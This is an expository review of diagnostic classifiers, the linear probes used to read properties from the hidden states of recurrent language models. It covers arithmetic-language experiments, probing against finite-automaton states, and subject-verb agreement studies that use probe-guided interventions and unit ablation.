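# Extending automated probing of recurrent language models to many hypotheses and many models

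## Diagnostic classifiers and the two ways of extending them

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small model that learns to predict a chosen property from the internal states of a neural network. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network retains, for example whether a network processing an English sentence retains the information that the subject was plural. The method took shape around 2016, partly in work on recurrent networks, which were then the standard tool for processing language. That early work tested a few hypotheses on a few small networks. The method can be extended to more hypotheses or to more networks, and the two extensions have different requirements.

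### Language models, recurrent networks and hidden states

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict words, or pieces of words, from their context. After "The papers that the author wrote", a good one gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A recurrent network makes such predictions by reading the text one step at a time. At step t it takes in the current word as a list of numbers, x_t (the word's embedding, which the network learns in training), and combines it with a list of numbers left over from the step before, h_(t-1). The result is a new list, h_t, the hidden state. In the simplest design, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, the rule is

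h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)

Here W and U are matrices and b is a list of constants. All three are set during training and stay the same at every step. The function tanh squashes each number to between −1 and 1. An output layer turns h_t into a prediction by multiplying it by another matrix and converting the result into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. h_t has the same size at every step. In a single-layer network of this kind, it is the only thing that passes from one step to the next, so it must contain whatever the network retains of the sentence so far.

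Elman's network can in theory retain information for many steps, but in practice it often fails to learn long-distance dependencies because the training signal fades as it passes back through the steps, as Hupkes (2020) explains in her dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*. The usual remedy is to add gates, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from x_t and h_(t-1) and multiplies with other values to control how much information passes through. The LSTM (long short-term memory network, 1997) also adds a second list, the memory cell, with the rule c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t, where ⊙ multiplies the lists number by number. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell stays, and the input gate i_t sets how much of a new candidate c̃_t is added. An output gate o_t then yields the hidden state,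 h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t). The GRU (gated recurrent unit, 2014) has no separate cell. Its reset gate controls how much the candidate h̃_t draws on the previous hidden state, and its update gate u_t mixes the old state with the candidate using the rule h_t = (1 − u_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + u_t ⊙ h̃_t. (Some papers equivalently swap u_t and 1 − u_t.) An LSTM's recurrent state, meaning everything that passes from one step to the next, therefore includes both h_t and c_t, so a probe on h_t alone examines only part of it.

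### How a probe works

The obvious way to find out what a hidden state contains is to plot it. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei did this in 2015 for a character-level language model, and found single cells that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks and others that tracked sentence length. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, tried the same on a GRU with only fifteen hidden units. Even with so few units, the plots were hard to interpret. Two cells seemed to switch at the right moments, but this was not enough to establish whether the network computed the variable in question. Plots also miss anything that several cells encode jointly, and nobody can inspect them for thousands of sentences.

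Their alternative is based on the idea that if a network keeps track of something, it should be possible to read it off the network's hidden states. The procedure works as follows, with sentence length as the example.

1. State a hypothesis, precise enough to give a value at every step. Here: the network keeps count of the words it has read.
2. Derive the target z_t for each step. For "The papers are long" the targets are 1, 2, 3 and 4.
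3. Run the network over a collection of sentences with its weights frozen, and record h_t at every step. If the weights could still change, the network might learn to count because of the probe.
4. Fit a linear probe from h_t to z_t. For a number such as length, the probe's guess is w · h_t + a, and the fitting procedure picks the weights w and the constant a that bring the guesses closest to the targets. For a category such as singular or plural, the probe computes one such sum per category and picks the highest.
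5. Score the probe on sentences that played no part in the fitting, by its average error for a number or its accuracy for a category.

A linear probe can find a count that plots of individual units don't show. Suppose one unit's activation rises by 0.05 with each of the first ten words and then stays flat, while another's stays at zero for ten words and then rises by 0.05 per word. Neither plot looks like a counter, but twenty times the sum of the two activations is exactly the number of words so far, and a linear probe will find those weights. The probe also gives a numerical score, whereas a plot has to be judged by eye. Researchers can break that score down, for instance to see after how many words the count starts to go wrong.

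The probe is linear because it should only read out information that is already present, and a more powerful model might work out the answer by itself. The network's own output layer also applies a linear map to h_t, so it is reasonable to look for information in that form. Hupkes and colleagues point out that this reasoning does not apply to the gates, whose values take effect only after a multiplication and a non-linear function. Researchers have long disagreed about how much a good score proves, even with a linear probe.

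A hypothesis can also be much more complex than a word count. It can be any step-by-step strategy that specifies a value at each step. For example, two strategies for computing a nested sum give different subtotals after the same word, and a researcher can fit one probe to each set of subtotals and see which performs better.

Several groups arrived at this procedure at about the same time. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight classified the hidden states of a recurrent translation system by grammatical properties, and Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for networks that process images. That year, Adi, Kermany, Belinkov and colleagues, in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained a classifier to predict the number of words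 in a sentence from the single vector that represents it. The name "diagnostic classifier", which means the same as "probing classifier", comes from *Diagnostic Classifiers* by Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016). Their version has a target for every step, which suits a network that processes its input in order. Hupkes lists five other papers that independently proposed similar techniques.

### What "automated" can mean

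As a general method, diagnostic classification automates only the fitting and scoring of the probe. Given the hidden states and the targets, a computer can do both quickly, since a linear probe that predicts one number from a fifteen-unit hidden state has only sixteen parameters to fit. Someone still has to think of the hypothesis and then produce the labels.

Some labels are trivial to produce, while others take a great deal of work. A program can count words or build the word-content task of Adi and colleagues, in which a classifier receives a sentence vector and a word vector and decides whether the word occurs in the sentence. The program picks a random word from each sentence as the positive example. For the negative example, it picks a word that is absent from the sentence but is a positive example elsewhere in the data, so that the classifier cannot decide from the word alone.

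*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) takes a more ambitious approach and uses a finite automaton as the source of labels. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one state to another with each symbol and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. The researchers ran a recurrent network and the smallest automaton for the same language on the same sequences, and labelled each hidden state with the state that the automaton had reached. They then tested whether a classifier could recover the automaton's state from the hidden state. A program can generate any number of these labels with almost no effort.

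This requires knowing the automaton. Researchers know it for an artificial language, and Veldhoen and colleagues could likewise compute their targets with a few lines of code because the meanings in their artificial language were fully defined. English has no such complete definition, but a parser, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, can label some properties. Hupkes describes how Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million examples of verbs that must agree with a singular or plural subject from an automatically parsed Wikipedia corpus. These labels are only as accurate as the parser. For properties that no program can judge reliably, researchers depend on human annotations, and Belinkov observes that this ties probing to existing datasets, which often cover only English and only certain properties.

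Proposing the hypothesis is the hardest of these jobs to automate. Hupkes writes in her dissertation that diagnostic classification can only confirm or reject hypotheses that the researcher has already come up with, and that it is of no use for open-ended exploration. Better probes and more easily obtained labels do not remove this limit. If the network tracks a variable that nobody has thought to test, no score will reveal it, however many tests are run automatically. Belinkov adds a worry about bias, since researchers will tend to probe for properties that they already believe matter for the network's task.

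This limit is not absolute, though, because a probe's mistakes can suggest what to try next. When Hupkes and colleagues plotted their probes' predictions over time, the curves changed smoothly where the hypothesis implied sudden jumps, and they concluded that a version of the hypothesis with more gradual updates would fit better. But the researchers noticed this themselves, and a person would still have had to write down the revised hypothesis. Attempts to have a system propose the hypotheses itself came later, and Belinkov knew of only one isolated effort to do so.

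### Hypotheses as rows, models as columns

The open question is easiest to state as a table, with a row for each hypothesis, a column for each model and a probe's score in each cell. The small version below shows which cells the Amsterdam group's early work filled. Veldhoen and colleagues tested whether a GRU encodes the running total, and Hupkes's dissertation tested whether an LSTM language model encodes the number of the subject. Question marks show the pairs those works leave open.

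| Hypothesis | Source of the labels | GRU trained on arithmetic | LSTM trained on English text | Recurrent language model built since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of a nested sum | short program | tested | ? | ? |
| Number of words read so far | counting | ? | ? | ? |
| Subject is singular or plural | parser or annotators | no meaning | tested | ? |

Coverage is the share of all pairs of hypothesis and model that someone has tested. Researchers can raise it by testing more hypotheses or more models. A new hypothesis needs a new set of labels, but it can be tested on hidden states that researchers have already recorded. A new model has to be run over the text, but most of the labels carry over, with some realignment if the model splits words into different pieces. Testing a hundred hypotheses on fifty models takes a hundred sets of labels, fifty runs and five thousand probes.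 The probing is already automatic, and most of the human labour goes into devising the hypotheses and labelling the text for them.

For the columns, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a model. Two training runs of the same design can reach different solutions if they start from different random values. Hupkes reports that Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 LSTMs on a small task of chaining lookup tables, and only 2% of them scored above 80% on new combinations. Hupkes and colleagues trained twenty GRUs and probed the best one. Their result fills a cell for that network, but does not by itself show that GRUs in general work that way.

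Comparing scores along a row is even harder. In Belinkov's formal description, a score depends on the probe, the data used to fit and test it, the network, and the network's training data. Published models have usually been trained on different data, so a difference in their scores may come from the design or from the training data. He would like to see several designs trained on the same data, and one design trained on several datasets, but noted that such experiments were scarce.

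The founders of diagnostic classification argued in the abstract of their 2017 paper, published in a journal the following year, that the method, unlike most visualisation, scales up to larger and deeper recurrent networks and to real-life data. The argument is sensible, since plots become harder to read with every added unit, whereas a probe with a thousand weights is no harder to score than one with fifteen. But it was still a forecast, and they acknowledged in the discussion that they had not yet experimented with deeper, higher-dimensional networks or with real-world tasks. Their own network had fifteen hidden units and represented each word by two numbers.

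The forecast about size held up well. By 2020 Hupkes had used the method on a language model trained on English text, and others had applied it to translation systems and to BERT, a large language model without recurrence. But applying the method to larger networks is different from applying it to many networks or testing many hypotheses. Hupkes concluded in her dissertation that diagnostic classification is easy to apply and takes little computation, but needs clear hypotheses.

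## Controlled experiments on artificial languages

Hupkes and colleagues developed diagnostic classification on small networks that learned to do arithmetic, where the target for every step is easy to compute. In her dissertation, Hupkes gives another reason for starting with an artificial language, since success and failure on English are both hard to interpret. A network that does well may be using a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and when one does badly, another of the same design might still succeed. With an artificial language, researchers control the training and test data and can rule out many shortcuts in advance.

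### The arithmetic language

The language has 25 words: the whole numbers from minus ten to ten, "plus", "minus" and two brackets. Every expression is fully bracketed, and its meaning is its value, so "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" means 2. The researchers sorted expressions by how many numbers they contain, from one to nine. An expression with nine numbers also has eight operators and sixteen brackets, which makes 33 words.

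The networks read each expression word by word. After the last word, a linear output layer computed the answer, a single number, from the fifteen hidden units. Training reduced the squared error of this answer and gave no feedback on intermediate results. Brackets were treated as ordinary words, so the networks had to learn their effect from errors on whole expressions.

The researchers trained each network on 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths: one, two, four, five and seven numbers. Only 21 different expressions have one number and 882 have two, so the samples for those lengths contained many repeats. The researchers held back expressions with three, six, eight and nine numbers to test whether the networks could handle structures absent from the training data.

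They trained twenty Elman networks and twenty GRUs, each with its own starting weights and sample of expressions. Three of the Elman networks failed even on expressions with three numbers, and the researchers could not establish what the other seventeen had learned. Most of the GRUs generalised well, with an error that grew slowly as the expressions got longer. In her dissertation, Hupkes adds twenty LSTMs, which also generalised, and reports that the error of the gated networks did not jump at the lengths missing from training, which is hard to explain if a network has merely memorised its examples. The researchers then probed the best GRU to find out how it arrived at its answers.

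### Two ways of doing the same sum

The recursive strategy, which most people learn at school, is to work out the inner brackets first. When a bracket opens, the current result and the operator waiting to be applied go onto a stack (a list where the last item stored is the first to come off), and the calculation starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, the stored result and operator come off the stack, and the operator is used to combine the stored result with the value of the bracket.

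The cumulative strategy adds each number to a single running total, or subtracts it, as soon as the number arrives, without storing intermediate results. A second variable, the mode, records whether to add or subtract. A minus sign flips the mode and a plus sign leaves it unchanged. An opening bracket puts the current mode on a stack, and the matching closing bracket restores it. This works because subtracting a bracketed expression is the same as reversing the sign of everything inside it. For example, 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) equals 5 − 2 + 3 − 7.

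The table traces both strategies through this expression, using the pseudocode in Hupkes's dissertation. Each row shows the contents of memory after the word on the left.

| Word | Recursive: result | Recursive: stored results and operators | Cumulative: total | Cumulative: mode | Cumulative: stored modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 + | 0 | + | + |
| 5 | 5 | 0 + | 5 | + | + |
| − | 5 | 0 + | 5 | − | + |
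| ( | 0 | 0 +, 5 − | 5 | − | +, − |
| ( | 0 | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 5 | − | +, −, − |
| 2 | 2 | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 3 | − | +, −, − |
| − | 2 | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 3 | + | +, −, − |
| 3 | −1 | 0 +, 5 −, 0 + | 6 | + | +, −, − |
| ) | −1 | 0 +, 5 − | 6 | − | +, − |
| + | −1 | 0 +, 5 − | 6 | − | +, − |
| 7 | 6 | 0 +, 5 − | −1 | − | +, − |
| ) | −1 | 0 + | −1 | − | + |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | + | none |

After the word "3", the recursive strategy has computed the inner bracket, 2 − 3 = −1, while the cumulative strategy has computed 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The two strategies agree on the first three words and the last two, but disagree on the eight in between. Since both end at −1, the network's answers cannot show which strategy it uses, but its hidden states might.

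### What the probes found

The researchers fitted separate linear probes to the GRU's hidden states for the recursive result, the cumulative total and the cumulative mode. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the correlation between the probes' word-by-word predictions and the targets was 0.95 for the cumulative total and 0.52 for the recursive result. The probe for the mode was right 98 to 100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers, and 93% of the time on those with nine. The researchers concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy and is unlikely to keep a stack of intermediate results.

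Comparing the two strategies is more informative than either score alone. If the researchers had tested only the recursive strategy, they would have found a correlation of 0.52 and might have reported that the network partly works out the inner brackets first. But the two strategies share many of their values, so a probe for the recursive result can score well above zero on a network that never computes it. A score of 0.95 alone would also be open to doubt, because the probe might be detecting something simpler that correlates with the total. When both probes are linear and use the same hidden states from the same expressions, those shared conditions can't explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.52.

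The cumulative total might still be easier to decode with a linear probe, even if the network encoded both quantities, because it changes only when a number arrives, whereas the recursive result resets to zero at every opening bracket. The GRU might also use a third strategy that resembles the cumulative one on most words.

A rival hypothesis can be even more useful if it predicts a particular wrong answer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives an example from transformers, the non-recurrent design behind most current language models. The models had to track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. In both candidate methods, deeper layers account for longer stretches of the series, but in one, an early layer first computes the parity, meaning whether the rearrangements amount to an odd or even number of swaps. Three objects have six possible orders, three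 of each parity. A probe on a layer that encodes only the parity should therefore give the correct order a probability of one third, and in one group of models it did at around the second layer.

### Where the cumulative strategy fitted badly

The probe for the cumulative total did extremely well on left-branching expressions, in which all the brackets open at the start, such as ( ( ( 3 − 1 ) − 5 ) − 4 ). It did poorly on right-branching ones, in which all the brackets close at the end, such as ( 3 − ( 1 − ( 5 − 4 ) ) ). The GRU's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions.

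The cumulative strategy implies the opposite. In a left-branching expression, a bracket closes before almost every new number, so the strategy constantly uses the stored modes. In a right-branching expression, no bracket closes until after the last number, so the stored modes never affect the total. If the network had a stack with limited capacity, the left-branching expressions should have been harder.

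The pattern also limits what we can conclude from the good scores. In a left-branching expression, the recursive strategy stores only zeros, because no number has arrived by the time the brackets open. Its result therefore equals the cumulative total after every word, and a perfect score on such expressions cannot favour either strategy. The two strategies differ only on expressions in which a bracket opens after a number, and the cumulative probe did worst on expressions in which all the brackets are of this kind. It still scored much better than the recursive probe on the 5,000 longer expressions, so the experiment is good evidence against the recursive strategy and weaker evidence that the network follows the cumulative strategy as written.

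In her dissertation, Hupkes compared two ways of keeping track of the mode. The full stack described above stores the mode at every opening bracket, while the other stack stores it only when a minus sign comes directly before the bracket. In a left-branching expression, every minus sign applies to a single number, so there is almost nothing to store. In a right-branching expression, nearly every minus sign applies to a long bracket, and the network has to detect when that bracket closes. The minus-only stack therefore explains why right-branching expressions are harder.

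It also requires variables that the full stack does not. One is whether the current word lies inside at least one bracket that follows a minus sign, and another is how many brackets must close before the network is outside all such brackets. In ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), the word "3" is inside such a bracket and two brackets have to close. Hupkes tested these variables on both the LSTMs and the GRUs, and reported averages and the scores of the best network of each type. Nearly all the networks encoded the first variable, and the probes' error on the number of brackets was very low. Further probes could recover minus signs nested inside the scope of other minus signs.

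Hupkes concluded that the networks approximate the cumulative strategy with this shortcut. The explanation is plausible and covers more networks than the original experiment, but it rests on a weaker test. She fitted probes to the variables that the minus-only stack needs but reports none for the contents of the full stack, so there is no second score to compare. She also devised the minus-only stack to explain the difference between left- and right-branching expressions, so that difference is not independent support for it.

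The probes could also show where a network encoded a variable. For the variable "inside a bracket that follows a minus sign", the probe's large weights were spread over several units, which suggested a distributed code. Hupkes then tested each unit alone by setting all the other weights to zero. In both the best GRU and the best LSTM, a single unit was enough to predict the variable almost perfectly. A probe's weights can therefore be a poor guide to how many units a network needs to encode something. She found no single unit like this among the GRU's gates, where the variable was spread over many values. The gates encoded the two bracket variables much better than the mode and barely encoded the running total, as expected of units that control updates rather than store results.

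### Finite automata as a supply of hypotheses

Each of these hypotheses took someone time and thought to devise. A finite automaton provides one without that work, because its states already specify what has to be remembered at each step. For example, an automaton that decides whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A program can generate random automata, train networks on sequences from each, and use the automaton's states as the probe's labels. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages.

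Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, studied about 500 random regular languages whose automata had up to 14 states. For each language, they trained one recurrent network on 1,000 sequences, half of which belonged to the language. They then probed the network by training classifiers to predict the state of the minimal automaton, the smallest one that recognises the language. Linear classifiers did as well as non-linear ones, but accuracy was generally not very high and fell as the number of states grew.

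Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks represented some of the automaton's states as one, so they used a program to find which states to merge. In each round, it tried every pair and merged the one that gave the classifier the highest accuracy. Merging raises accuracy in any case, since a classifier with only one state to choose from is always right, but the program's merges raised it more than random merges did. Many of the program's merges also made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, it first merged states for reading runs of the letters a to d in different parts of the address. On this evidence, the minimal automaton can be the wrong hypothesis about a network even when it describes the language perfectly, because the network may distinguish fewer states.

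*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, by Muškardin and colleagues (2023), reports a different result from a larger set of networks. They used 59 regular languages, 54 randomly generated and five from earlier research. The random automata had up to 12 states and 72 transitions (rules for moving from one state to another when a certain symbol arrives). For each language, they trained LSTMs, GRUs and two versions of Elman's network in three sizes, with two training runs for each combination. Of the resulting 1,416 networks, they kept the 1,350 that classified at least 80% of new sequences correctly. For the LSTMs, they joined the hidden state to the memory cell so that the classifier had access to the whole recurrent state.

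They then tried to separate the automaton's states with two linear methods. Logistic regression separated all the states perfectly in 91% of the networks, and linear discriminant analysis, which makes stronger assumptions about how the data are spread, did so in 74%. The GRUs had the most orderly hidden states, and both methods separated them perfectly in 88% of GRUs. A perfect result here means that linear boundaries separate the roughly 10,000 hidden states in the sample. It does not measure how well a probe would do on new sequences.

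The difference from the 2019 result may come from training. Muškardin and colleagues trained each network on 50,000 sequences instead of 1,000, and stopped only after three consecutive rounds of perfect accuracy on validation data. They also found that hidden states fell into cleaner groups as accuracy rose during training. So the merged states that Michalenko and colleagues found may be partly due to networks not having fully learned their languages.

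They also grouped the hidden states without using any labels, and the groups turned out to be finer than the automaton's states. A clustering method called k-means matched the automaton perfectly in 58% of the networks, but only when it could form eight times as many groups as the automaton had states. The networks thus seem to use several distinct regions for a single automaton state. (A related line of research, which includes *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), extracts a whole automaton from a network's hidden states instead of testing a known one.)

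For any two states of a minimal automaton, some continuation leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other. A network that recognises the language without error must therefore distinguish the states somehow, so its accuracy already shows that the information is there. The classifier's high scores show that this information is also available in linear form, which the task does not require. A network that makes errors need not distinguish every pair of states. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports such a case for transformers. The model learned two artificial languages perfectly, and a linear classifier could separate the automaton's states. It did not learn a third language perfectly, and there the states were mixed together and even a non-linear probe could not fully separate them.

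Automata make it easy to test many hypotheses on many networks, but Muškardin and colleagues tested only 1.7% of the possible pairs. Each of their 1,350 networks learned one language, and they tested it only against the automaton for that language, although their 59 automata allowed 79,650 pairs. Most of the remaining pairs would be uninteresting, since there is little reason to expect a network trained on one random language to track the states of another. Testing many hypotheses on one network is more worthwhile for a language model, which may encode thousands of different variables.

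### Networks that fail to learn the state

In the most thorough recent experiment of this type, Allchin (2026, *When Does Reward Teach State?*) used rewards to train GRUs to steer an automaton whose state they could not observe. Each step added one symbol to the sequence. The network chose about half of these symbols, and the rest were random. It received a reward only at the end, if the automaton had reached an accepting state. It saw every symbol, so it had enough information to work out the state.

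Allchin first made sure that a failure would mean something. When he trained a GRU directly on the correct states, it learned to predict them perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. If a network trained by reward did not encode the state, the reason could not be a lack of capacity. He also corrected the probe's score for guessing, using the formula

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

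where "majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If the most common state accounts for 40% of steps and the probe is right on 70% of them, the recovery is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Allchin counted a network design as having failed on an automaton if the average recovery over five training runs was below 0.5.

He tested 153 random automata with three to seven states, and the probe's success depended heavily on their structure. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same state, so the effect of early symbols never disappears. One example is the automaton that checks for an even number of 1s. An automaton that records only whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1 also has two states, but it is not a permutation automaton, because each new symbol erases the effect of all earlier ones. The probe failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20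 of the 50 others. Using a non-linear probe instead of a linear one changed very little, as did setting the threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

Most of the networks on which the probe failed had also failed at the task. Across these 106 automata, the median success rate was 48% of the best achievable, and only two reached 85%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that networks often succeed without encoding the state. It does show that poor performance is an unreliable sign that a network has not encoded the state. In nine tasks where the networks clearly fell short of the best achievable reward, the probe's margin over the majority guess ranged from 3 to 65 percentage points, because some networks had learned the state but still chose badly, while others had not learned it.

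One of Allchin's further experiments is relevant to language models because it trained networks to predict, as language models are trained to do. On a counter with five states, networks trained by reward alone gave a probe margin of 14 points. Allchin then showed them an extra symbol at each step, which identified the current state one time in ten and was noise otherwise, and trained them to predict it. The margin rose to 47 points. With the extra symbols but no prediction task, it was 38 points, so most of the gain came from the more informative input. What language models learn to track will likewise depend on how much the text reveals about it.

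Allchin also changed the activations in the direction the probe had identified, to test whether the network's next choice would change as the automaton implied. He did this for five training runs on one task where the state was easy to decode. In three runs, the edit changed the choice more often than a random edit of the same size did. In the other two it did not, so a probe can evidently find a state that has little influence on what the network does.

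### Why the results do not carry over directly to English

The lack of a complete definition of English is a bigger problem than the shortage of labels. If a probe fails to find the states of a known minimal automaton, the network has not encoded them in a form that the probe can read, but if it fails to find a state that a linguist has proposed for English, the proposal may be wrong. The rival strategies for arithmetic were also easy to compare because each one specified a value after every word, whereas two theories of English grammar may differ only on certain constructions and may not specify what a reader has worked out halfway through a sentence.

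Finite automata are also a limited model of language. They have no stack, so they cannot handle brackets nested to arbitrary depth, and they can handle the arithmetic language only if the length of its expressions is capped. English has nested clauses, as well as the ambiguity, idioms and irregular forms that Hupkes and colleagues deliberately left out.

One way around the problem is to infer an automaton from real data. Allchin did this with the logs of seven administrative processes, including loan applications, building permits and traffic fines. Five of the automata had only two states, and he cautions that his results apply to these approximations, not to the full processes. An automaton inferred from English text would be a far cruder approximation, so a low probe score could mean either that the network does not represent the automaton's state or that the automaton is inaccurate.

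Scale is a separate issue. The networks in the arithmetic study were tiny, and the largest automaton in any of these studies had 20 states. Allchin made a preliminary attempt with Qwen2.5 transformer language models of up to 14 billion parameters, which he adapted to counting tasks. Recovery of the state fell from 0.48–0.62 on sequences of eight steps to 0.13–0.25 at 24 steps, so even the states of a small artificial counter were hard to recover in a large language model.

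Researchers can compare rival hypotheses on English if the hypotheses make different predictions for the same words. They have to do this for single variables, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, without specifying everything else the network computes.

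## Close studies of a single recurrent language model

Whether the subject of an English sentence is singular or plural is a good variable to start with because the grammar usually makes the answer clear. A present-tense verb must agree in number with its subject, so "the dog chases the cat" is correct and "the dog chase the cat" is not. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers used this rule to study one recurrent language model in unusual detail. They showed that the network encodes the subject's number and worked out much of how it stores the number and where its errors come from.

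### Subject-verb agreement as a test

When a verb comes right after its subject, a model can choose the right form by learning which word pairs are common. The test is harder when other words separate the two, especially a noun of the opposite number, which researchers call an attractor. In "the boys near the car greet", the noun closest to the verb is the singular "car", but the verb must be plural to agree with "boys". The model has to detect the subject's number, retain it across the intervening words and ignore the attractor.

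The test needs no extra training. The researcher runs the model on the sentence up to the verb and compares the probabilities of the two forms. The model passes if

P(greet | the boys near the car) > P(greets | the boys near the car)

Linzen and colleagues introduced this test in 2016 and concluded that learning to predict words was not enough for a recurrent network to master long-distance agreement. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) challenged this conclusion with better-tuned LSTMs in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. For each of four languages, they trained 68 LSTMs with different settings on about 90 million words of Wikipedia text. Their test sentences had at least three words between the two words that must agree. They also made nonsense versions by replacing every content word with a random word of the same grammatical form, so that a model could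 not rely on meaning. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the model should prefer "finds" to "find".

In English, the five LSTMs that were best at predicting text averaged 81.0% accuracy on the original sentences and 74.1% on the nonsense ones. Always picking the more common verb form would have scored 65.9% and 42.5%. The Italian LSTMs reached 92.1% and 85.5%, not far below the 94.5% and 88.4% that Italian speakers scored.

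Gulordava and colleagues released one of their trained English models, which has two LSTM layers of 650 units each. Much of the close work on recurrent language models uses it.

### Probing every component at every word

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, ran this network on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word they recorded the hidden state, memory cell and three gates of each layer, and labelled each activation by whether the main verb was singular or plural. They fitted ten probes, one for each component of each layer. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one and on sentences where it did the reverse. The table gives accuracy averaged over all words, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

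| Component | Layer 1, network right | Layer 1, network wrong | Layer 2, network right | Layer 2, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Memory cell | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Forget gate | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

The second layer encodes number much more clearly than the first. The probes do far worse on sentences that the network gets wrong, which is some evidence that the network uses the information the probes detect.

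Within each sentence, the probes' accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb and fell in between. Yet the network usually chose the right verb, so it must have retained the number somehow. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that the encoding changed over the course of the sentence. They fitted a separate probe for each position and tested it at all the other positions, a technique borrowed from neuroscience. On sentences that the network got right, the probes fitted at the subject and at the verb worked poorly elsewhere, while those fitted in between worked about equally well throughout that stretch, even after an attractor. So the network seems to encode number in one way when it reads the subject or verb, and in another while it carries the number forward. Automated probing has to allow for this, because a single probe fitted to all positions at once can underestimate what the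 network retains.

In the same analysis, on sentences that the network got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, accuracy fell below 50%, meaning the probes predicted the attractor's number more often than the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that an important part of the problem is how the network first encodes the subject.

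### Using a probe to change the network's states

To test whether the network uses the information that the probes found, the researchers carried out an intervention, changing the network's internal states and checking whether its predictions changed accordingly.

1. Fit four probes that predict number, one for the hidden state and one for the memory cell of each layer.
2. Run the network on a test sentence and pause it after the subject.
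3. Apply the probes and calculate the error E between their predictions and the correct number.
4. Calculate how E would change with each activation, and shift the activations slightly in the direction that reduces it. For the hidden state, the new value is h − 0.5 × ∂E/∂h, and the memory cell changes in the same way.
5. Let the network continue from the altered states, and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms.

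Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The starting scores are slightly lower than the published ones. The researchers could not explain the difference, but it may be because the published figures are averages over five models. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the log-probabilities were −5.75 for "suggests" and −5.70 for "suggest", so the model slightly favored the wrong form. After the intervention, they were −5.69 and −6.44. The scores for the other words in the sentence barely changed.

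This result is more convincing because the researchers altered the states at the subject, several words before the verb. The change could affect the verb only if the network carried it forward. The probes' accuracy also stayed higher at later words, even for the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly.

Still, the effect was modest, and most of the errors remained. Their number fell from about nine to six on the 41 original sentences and from about 108 to 90 on the 369 nonsense ones. Perhaps the change to the network's state was too small, or perhaps many errors arise after the subject. Giulianelli and colleagues report no comparison with a random change of the same size, which Allchin later included in his experiment with automata. The procedure also requires the correct answer in step 3, so it can test whether the network uses the information but cannot fix a model whose right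 answers are unknown.

### Two units that store number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same network but started with ablation instead of probes. They set the activation of each of its 1,300 units to zero, one unit at a time, and tested the network on agreement each time. They generated their own sentences from seven templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, so that each set isolated one kind of difficulty.

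Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences when removed. Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. The table shows accuracy on some of the templates, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
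|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |

The researchers then plotted the gates of these two units to see how they retain the number. At a singular subject, the singular unit's forget gate is near 0 and its input gate is near 1, so the subject's number replaces the old content of the memory cell. Over the following words, the input gate closes and the forget gate rises to nearly 1, so the cell barely changes and an attractor cannot overwrite it. Just before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's connections to the output layer raise the probability of singular verbs relative to plural ones. The plural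 unit works the same way for plural subjects.

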